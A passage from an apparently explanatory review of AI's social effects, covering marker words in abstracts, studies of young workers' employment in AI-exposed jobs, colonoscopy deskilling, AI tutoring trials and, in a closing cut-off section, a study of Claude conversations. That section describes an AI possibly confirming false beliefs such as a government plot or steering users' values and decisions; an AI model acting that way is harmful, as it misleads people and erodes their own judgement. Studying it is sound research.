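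In Korean, the evidence points more towards changes in the models. The share of abstracts containing the word for "contribute" fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. When Lee had models draft abstracts, the two models from 2024 used the word in over 70% of their drafts, while those from 2026 used it in 5% to 20%.

A fixed list of markers is therefore a poor instrument for long-term monitoring. It could show AI use falling while real use was rising, just as the satellites' drifting orbits produced a false decline. Researchers can update the list, but they then have to connect the old measurements with the new ones. Hubarava and Ineichen's regression missed a clear change in the use of "delve". Because the word's use rose and then fell, its estimated change in slope was slightly negative and not significant. They found more lasting changes in features that authors are less likely to notice,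 such as word length and sentence structure.

### From words to thoughts

The studies of writing show convincingly that AI has changed the vocabulary of scientific abstracts. The evidence that it has changed how people speak is good but more limited. Neither finding shows that people now think differently. A researcher who writes "delve into" instead of "explore" may hold the same views as before.

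Some of the changes go beyond swapping one word for another. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) found that whole groups of words with similar meanings often rose together in PubMed abstracts, while the adjective "important" declined. If "crucial" had only replaced its synonyms, they should have declined as it rose. The study concludes that AI is changing what abstracts express and emphasise, as well as their wording. This finding is about texts, many of which AI helped to write, and their authors may not have shared the new emphasis.

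Writing may also be becoming more uniform. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Southern California found a sharp drop in the variety of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media after ChatGPT's release. Holzwarth and colleagues found that papers from countries where English is not the main language used to contain fewer of the marker words than other papers, but had almost caught up by 2025. Authors who write in the same style can still reach opposite conclusions. A Korean scientist who uses AI to turn a rough draft into fluent English may change most of the words without changing the argument, and readers who could not have followed the draft will benefit.

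AI could also change opinions without leaving a trace in vocabulary. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI made people's paragraphs seem more extreme, which it could do without using any unusual words. If developers removed all of their models' verbal habits, the counts of marker words would return to normal, but any influence on opinion could continue.

Yakura and colleagues ask whether chatbots pass on ways of thinking as readily as they pass on words. Their experiment cannot answer this, because a person can start calling a cup a mug without changing any belief. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs and reasoning directly, before they started using AI and again later, at times when they were not using it.

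## 2022 to 2026: Young workers' jobs and the rival explanations

Governments and payroll companies keep monthly records on millions of workers, so the data on jobs are better than the data on most of AI's other possible social effects. But changes in employment are harder to attribute than changes in scientific vocabulary, because employment depends on the whole economy. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, American interest rates were rising, technology companies were ending a hiring rush, and many office jobs had gone remote. Most of the research concerns people in their early twenties, whose first jobs often consist of standardised tasks that AI might take over.

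### Which jobs are exposed

Employment records rarely show who uses AI at work, so economists rank occupations by an exposure measure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or already does. The most widely used measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1 and two score 0.5, its exposure is 5/10, or 0.5. Researchers then usually sort occupations into five groups, called quintiles, from least to most exposed.

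The GPT-4 ratings don't measure use, so a bookkeeper whose employer has banned chatbots is still in an occupation rated as highly exposed. The Anthropic Economic Index measures use by counting how often people ask Anthropic's model Claude for help with each task. It also separates requests that hand over the whole task from those in which the person and the AI work together, but it covers only Anthropic's users.

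Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to pay better, require more education and be easier to do from home, so anything else that affected office workers after 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

### Comparing changes in two groups

The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one:

estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

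The second bracket represents the counterfactual, which is valid only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before AI arrived.

The comparison also assumes that AI doesn't affect employment in the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and 50 of the first group become baristas because they can't find office work. Exposed employment is then 950, which is 9.5% below the 1,050 in other jobs, although total employment hasn't changed.

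Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, make this kind of comparison using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. With November 2022 employment set at 100, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen to about 89 in the two most exposed quintiles of jobs by June 2026 and risen to about 110 in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed quintiles was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three.

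Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%, so there was no sign of economy-wide displacement. Even among 22- to 25-year-olds, total employment fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In a regression on a longer-running set of firms, employment in the most exposed quintile, relative to the least exposed, fell by 17.9 points among 22- to 25-year-olds and rose by 0.1 points among 35- to 40-year-olds. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a triple difference of −18.0 points, which excludes the effect of anything that affected exposed occupations equally at all ages.

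The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or growing in those where people mostly work with it. This difference is the most distinctive part of the pattern, since there is no obvious reason for interest rates or remote work to affect one kind of occupation more than the other.

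### A larger gap and a weaker regression

The Stanford researchers reported a 13% decline in August 2025 and raised the estimate to 16% in November (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Both figures came from a regression that controlled for changes affecting a whole firm, such as a loss of customers. The 19% figure comes from a simpler comparison without that control. By that simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in a year.

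The estimate with firm controls has become less certain. In the August 2025 version, the estimated decline in the most exposed quintile was 11.7 log points (for small changes, one log point is roughly one percent). With newer data, better occupation codes and the same rules for including firms, it is 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. The estimated decline in the second most exposed quintile grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. A looser rule for including firms gives significant declines in both quintiles. The headline number has grown, but the evidence for a gap within firms now depends more on the analysts' choices.

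The gap is also much smaller in government survey data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in ADP's payroll records but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small firms outside the sample.

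### The case for interest rates

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the diagnosis is wrong. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) examines 238 million online job advertisements and finds that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The peak coincided with the start of the steepest rise in interest rates in 40 years. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and they consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Those sectors employ 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile and under 2% in the least exposed.

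They also doubt that AI could have affected jobs so quickly. Almost half of the decline for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT's underlying model into their software that March, and it did not launch a version with security assurances for businesses until August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large American firms even planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

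They explain the age pattern by noting that a group aged 22 to 25 depends on new hires to keep up its numbers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year hired nobody and laid nobody off, the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. The youngest group would shrink by a quarter, while older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would move up into them. A general hiring freeze would therefore look like a loss of entry-level jobs. In their data, advertisements for junior and senior positions fell roughly in parallel.

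This explains why the number of young workers can fall without employers replacing juniors in particular. It explains less well why the gap kept growing. In the example, the youngest group would stop shrinking as soon as hiring resumed and would recover fully when the missing year-group turned 26. The gap was still widening in 2026, which implies that hiring for exposed jobs stayed weak for years, even after interest rates began to fall.

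### The Stanford reply

In February, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the jobs most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap appeared both in occupations with above-average sensitivity to rates and in those with below-average sensitivity.

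Both sides rely on a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that changes in interest rates affect workers with easily automated tasks more than others, whereas the Stanford researchers use its estimates for individual occupations. Work that seemed easy to automate in 2020 may not be the work that language models now do best. The estimates also come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't separate young workers from old. They are therefore a weak guide to how the 2022 rate increases affected junior office jobs.

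When the Stanford researchers controlled for changes affecting whole firms, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors had probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start fits the speed at which firms adopted AI much better than an earlier one does, but that date depends on a kind of regression that later proved sensitive to the choice of sample.

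*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, uses government records that link workers to employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hiring. Hiring began to fall immediately after the release, which is hard to explain by AI too, unless employers were already hiring less because of what they expected AI to do soon.

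### Remote work, overhiring and education

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded that remote work had made firms reluctant to hire inexperienced people and was the key driver of higher unemployment among recent graduates, according to AP's *Young and unemployed?* (2026). Managers may find it harder to train beginners over video calls.

The economists P. J. Lambert and Y. Schindler reached a similar conclusion from online professional profiles and job advertisements. In their regression, AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on payroll records and got the opposite result. Each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a junior share 1.52 points lower in 2025 than in 2019, and remote work had no negative effect. But the same coefficient was already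 −0.59 in 2018 and −0.64 in 2022, before AI could have had much influence, so less than a point of the 2025 figure seems to have appeared after 2022.

When two causes produce similar patterns, as in the regression example with overlapping fingerprints, small differences between datasets can change which cause researchers attribute the effect to. Remote work and AI may also act together, since firms that went remote were more likely to adopt AI later.

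The end of technology companies' hiring rush explains less of the gap. It is essentially unchanged when the Stanford researchers leave out computer occupations and only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

Education makes the largest difference. In the table, each row adds controls for other characteristics of the occupation.

| Controls | Estimated gap (points) | Standard error |
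|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

*Change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues.*

With all three controls, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with no effect of AI or with one as large as the original estimate. The standard error grows because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed quintile, which leaves few similar jobs to compare.

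Whether to control for education depends on how AI affects work. If pandemic school closures made graduates less capable, education is a confounder and the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so a problem specific to graduates can't be the whole explanation.

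### Is graduate unemployment rising?

If AI were closing off entry-level jobs, one might expect more new graduates to be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. They studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months, when new graduates look for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with previous summers.

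They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the unemployment rate, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, appears to find the opposite. It reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. They were losing jobs no faster than others but taking longer to find new ones, which fits the fall in hiring in the payroll data.

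*Aggregate or Structural?*, by Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, estimates how much such workers matter for the whole labour market. It divides people by how steadily they had worked in the past and by their exposure to AI. The rate at which people left unemployment fell most among steady workers in exposed occupations, but that group is small and accounted for at most about a third of the total decline between July 2023 and March 2026. Less exposed workers accounted for about half. Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the divergence between groups to AI but don't test remote work as an alternative explanation.

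### How the studies can all be right

The studies ask different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at ages 22 to 25 | Less exposed occupations | November 2022 | 19% gap |
| Tucker | Employment at ages 22 to 24 | Less exposed industries and states | Late 2022 | 12% decline in the most exposed |
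| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates | Older graduates, young non-graduates | Previous four years | No significant rise in 2026 |
| Kaymak | Unemployment | Less exposed occupations | Late 2022 | Larger rise in exposed occupations |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | Rate of leaving unemployment | Less exposed workers | July 2023 | AI-related part is a minority of the decline |

A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop lowers employment in AI-exposed occupations without raising unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that this happens. Employment among new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors initially fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The payroll study found little change in base pay, but it compared pay within groups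 of occupations and did not follow people who ended up in other occupations.

The results also depend on which workers are counted. Fairlie and Wu looked at all recent graduates, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* puts 85% of young graduates in occupations with strong employment growth in recent years. A sharp fall in a few occupations could easily be hidden in the average. Kaymak's breakdown by occupation avoids this problem but misses unemployed people who have never worked, because American surveys classify the unemployed by their last job. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), follows job losses through unemployment insurance claims, which also miss most people looking for a first job.

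A late starting point can hide an early effect. Suppose graduate unemployment was 5% in the summer of 2022, rose to 6% in 2023 because of AI and stayed there. The rate in summer 2026 would be one percentage point above its 2022 level but only a quarter of a point above the average of the previous four summers. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in 2026, but weaker evidence against a rise that began earlier.

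Evidence from other countries is just as divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a Swedish study that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations, and OECD work that found no distinct effect. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Danish researchers who could see which workplaces had adopted AI. The researchers found that early-career employment had declined there too, but that AI was not the cause.

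### Detection without attribution

The relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations counts as a detection, at least at ADP's client firms. The regression estimate without controls is five times its standard error, and Tucker found a fall in separate government records. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) also reports a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

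However, a standard error based on differences between occupations does not measure how much the gap normally varies over time. The payroll record begins in 2018, and much of its baseline falls during the pandemic. Exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only undid the pandemic gain, and the remaining 17 or so took the gap below its level in 2018 and 2019. That further drop is not much larger than the pandemic gain, the one big swing on record before ChatGPT, so the detection is less secure than the regression makes it look.

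None of these results is attribution in the sense climate scientists use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe theirs as early indicators, not causal estimates. Borovičková and Macaluso's "one-third" is the share of the decline that occurred among a group of exposed workers, some of whom would have taken longer to find work anyway. Tucker comes closest to dividing the decline among causes, but estimates only the effect of monetary policy, and the rest could reflect the effects of remote work and education as well as AI.

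If interest rates caused the decline in hiring, the effect of the 2022 increases should fade over time, whereas AI's effect should grow. The widening gap therefore favours AI over interest rates, but it does not rule out remote work, which has also persisted. Economists could also compare types of AI use. Among occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates and have similar shares of graduates, AI should reduce hiring where it does the whole task and not where it assists workers. Data on firms' own adoption of AI would be more informative than exposure ratings, but ADP does not reveal which firms are its clients, and firms that adopt AI may already have been planning to hire fewer people.

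Economists could also run the same comparison on earlier periods of rising interest rates, before generative AI existed. If young workers in the same occupations fell behind then too, interest rates would be a more plausible cause. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes historical comparisons, but its measure of sensitivity to interest rates was too weak to rule out interest rates as a cause. Japan could provide another test because its central bank kept its main rate below zero until March 2024. A similar gap among young Japanese office workers before then would be hard to attribute to higher domestic interest rates. However, Japanese firms hire graduates very differently and may have adopted AI at a different pace.

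## 2021 to 2026: Skills that may fade when AI does the work

People learn much of a trade in their first jobs, so weaker hiring of beginners could later become a shortage of skill. AI might also weaken the skills of people who keep their jobs, because they get less practice. This kind of loss is easy to miss, since most records of performance mix work done with AI and work done without it. If people use AI for a share u of their tasks, their average performance is

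P = u·A + (1 − u)·H

where A is how well they do with AI and H is how well they do without it. Suppose that a group of workers got 60% of cases right before AI arrived. They now use it for 90% of cases and get 80% of those right, while their unaided score has slipped to 50%. Their average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%. Their employer would see a gain of 17 points, although the workers had become worse at doing the job themselves. Only a measurement of H would reveal the loss.

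A few small studies have measured unaided performance. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, while the others scored 67%. The AI users had learned less from the task, but they had not lost anything they already knew. A 2018 study of accountants comes closer to testing whether people lose existing skills. When the accountants no longer had the automated (non-AI) software they had relied on for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

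### Fewer adenomas at four Polish centres

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have compared unaided performance before and after AI arrived. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark suspicious growths on the video during the examination.

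Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on or off automatically by date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 1,443 unaided examinations from roughly three months before and three months after the introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so all of them had learned to work without AI.

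The standard error of the difference is

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The difference before rounding is 6.05 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If every examination were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

They were not independent, because each doctor did an average of about 76. Lasting differences between doctors matter little, since the same doctors worked in both periods, but some doctors' rates may have changed much more than others'. If those changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over 19 doctors would add an error of 10/√19, or 2.3 points. The combined standard error would be 3.2 points and the interval would run from −0.3 to 12.4, which includes no change.

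Budzyń and colleagues also fitted a regression that gave each doctor a different usual rate. They estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived (interval 11% to 47% lower). But they assumed that AI had changed every doctor's odds by the same factor, and the effect seems to have differed between doctors. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The overall result may therefore depend on a few doctors.

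The researchers would have needed a longer baseline to show how much the rate normally changes from one quarter to the next, because no formula can determine that from these two periods alone.

### Patients, workload and season

Patients in the second period were a little younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain the 6.05-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by 29 percentage points (6.05 divided by the 20.8-point gap between the age groups). A three-year change in the median suggests a much smaller shift. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas, and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

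A change in the mix of patients is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The extra patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all patients in the unaided comparison. Doctors may also have hurried, although their total workload did not necessarily rise, since the screening examinations had stopped. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to check this.

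The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, case mix and trends over time among the possible explanations. Figures for the same months in earlier years would have made it possible to check for a seasonal effect.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had found without AI a few months earlier. If they had only become less attentive when the system was off, the rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. A change in the patients would explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower, as would a habit of searching less carefully even with AI on. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is also small enough to be chance.

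The falls were largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

*Adenoma detection rates in unaided examinations, calculated from the counts in Budzyń and colleagues.*

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk. But a centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three even if nothing else changes, because of regression to the mean. This could explain the differences between centres, but it could explain the overall fall only if the four centres' combined results had been unusually good that autumn.

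Even a real fall might not mean that doctors had lost an ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who work with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommend that hospitals monitor performance with and without AI separately. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall in the Polish study, though there were few of them. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating".

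### No clear loss in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion, using three years of data from one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

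They tracked the doctors' results using a cumulative sum, a running total of how far performance is ahead of or behind a target. In a simple version with a 25% target, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and any other examination subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients ends at 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5. The total would start to fall if the doctor's rate later dropped below 25%. In unaided examinations, doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

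An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as the first robust evidence against deskilling, but noted that developers of the AI system had helped carry out the study. A more serious limitation is that every doctor worked with AI, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. If three years of practice had added five points to their rate and reliance on AI had taken away three, their rate would still have risen by two.

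In February 2026 *Endoscopy* published an exchange of letters about these data. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the group without AI. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Okumura answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres, so doctors were unlikely to have overlooked them, and the two groups had probably differed in some way that the matching did not account for.

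The reply gives the cancer rates as 1.8% and 0.7%, but 31 and 16 cancers in two groups of 2,356 patients each would be 1.3% and 0.7%. The published percentages may be shares of all the growths found, which would exaggerate the difference if doctors found more small growths with AI. The counts of the most abnormal adenomas were nearly equal, at 79 and 72.

The exchange raises a problem with the indicator, though it does not settle whether doctors lost skill. The adenoma detection rate counts a tiny growth and a dangerous one equally. If AI mainly helps doctors notice tiny growths, the rate may rise even though patients are no better protected.

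A Norwegian trial came closer to testing for lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least five millimetres.

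| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of examinations with a growth of at least five millimetres, from Pedersen and colleagues.*

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error included a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and some did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

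The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A doctor used to waiting for the system's signals might search less actively on days without it, then recover once it is permanently removed. Patients examined on days without the system would still be worse off.

### The veterans' study measured something else

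The largest study of AI in colonoscopy covers more than 334,000 examinations, but it cannot show whether doctors lost skill at working without AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others.

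This is good evidence that making AI available helped doctors find more adenomas. However, the researchers had no record of which examinations doctors had used it in, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The 54.9% is therefore P in the formula above, an average of aided and unaided work. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about three-quarters reported using AI in more than 80% of screening and follow-up examinations. If doctors used AI in 80% of the examinations and their unaided detection had fallen by six points, to 44.7%, an aided rate of 57.5% would still have produced the observed average, since 0.8 × 57.5 + 0.2 × 44.7 = 54.9.

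Dominitz and colleagues write that deskilling "remains undetermined". An accompanying editorial, quoted in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), warns that AI could hide gaps in trainees' skills until they have to work without it.

### AI tutors with opposite results

For students, the main worry is that they will never learn a skill. But AI can also teach, and trials in 2026 found both gains and losses.

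Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons. They set the goals, had students work with Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual. On tests that an outside organisation wrote and administered, students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The uncertainty interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained more. In the fitted model, the estimated gain was about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average and 0.06 for a student who started one below.

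In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised access to a tutor among 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course and by 0.29 across all courses, though the second result was not significant at the 5% level. Students with access also participated less in their course's online activities, by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have replaced study habits that worked better.

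The two trials differed in almost everything, including the students' age, the subject and the outcome. The Sierra Leonean teachers built AI into lessons that they led themselves, whereas the Maryland students could use the tutor or ignore it. Other results suggest that the way people use a tutor matters. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that a researcher who found harm in a university study had also found hints that a little AI-supported practice helped struggling middle-school students in maths. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found gains with tools that instructors had designed for their own courses. Some of these tools withheld the answers to practice problems.

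Students sometimes do better, however, when their access to AI is unrestricted. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for a test. Those with a tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

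### From a trial to a whole population

These figures don't measure AI's overall effect on students, which depends first on how many students use it in each way. If 70% used AI as in Sierra Leone and 30% as in Maryland, and the effects were the same as in those studies, the average would be a gain of 0.07 standard deviations. With the shares reversed, it would be a loss of 0.18.

Students may also use AI more in a trial than they would outside one. In Sierra Leone, 69% of the students in the Gemini classes completed the requested 12 hours, and the estimated gain from doing so was 0.38 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary uptake of new educational tools is often around 5%. At 5% uptake, the average gain across all students would be 0.02 standard deviations. Far more than 5% of students use general chatbots, but often to get homework done, which is a different treatment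 from using one in a lesson that a teacher has planned.

A trial of one tutor measures the effect of adding it to whatever students already have. Students without the Maryland tutor could presumably still use ChatGPT, so the trial did not compare a university with AI to one without it. A trial lasting weeks or a single term also cannot show how schools and students adapt over several years. Teachers may set less homework, for example.

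### School test scores were already falling

International school tests avoid one of these problems. Students take them without a chatbot, so the scores measure unaided ability across whole countries. The best known is PISA, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives to 15-year-olds. Between 2018 and 2022, the average score in OECD countries fell by about 15 points in mathematics and 10 in reading. The 2022 tests were too early for ChatGPT to have affected the scores.

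The pandemic probably explains part of that fall, but average PISA scores in reading and science had been slipping since about 2012. In the United States, the average mathematics score of 13-year-olds on a long-running national test fell from 285 in 2012 to 280 in late 2019, before schools closed. By late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out, it was 271.

PISA's 2025 round was the first since chatbots became common. Any change in scores from 2022 would combine any effect of AI with the older decline and with recovery from the school closures. Reading scores fell by about 1.5 points a year between 2012 and 2018. At that pace, they would fall another four or five points in three years even without AI. PISA also ran only eight rounds from 2000 to 2022, and detecting a slow change in trend takes many measurements.

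Researchers could learn more by comparing skills than by waiting for average scores to change. If reliance on AI is weakening students' abilities, the losses should be largest in work they often hand to chatbots, such as writing an essay, and in the schools and countries where they do so most. School closures and smartphones would be less likely to produce that pattern. PISA's core tests don't ask students to write an essay, so researchers would need other tests to measure that skill.

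## Beliefs, judgement and institutions: the evidence so far

No standard test shows whether people still make up their own minds, whereas an exam can show whether students still write well without a chatbot. Long records are scarce. Gallup has asked about the death penalty since 1936, but nobody was counting in 2015 how often people asked someone else whether to leave their partner. Researchers also have not agreed on what to measure. A doctor either finds an adenoma or doesn't, but a loss of independent judgement could mean holding more false beliefs, deferring to others more often or making choices one later regrets. Even a clear change would have many possible causes, because elections, prices, wars and scandals affect opinion and trust as well.

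### Conversations that could distort judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Reality distortion:** Claude may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
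- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner's behaviour is "toxic".
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over a personal decision or action, such as what to write to an ex-partner.

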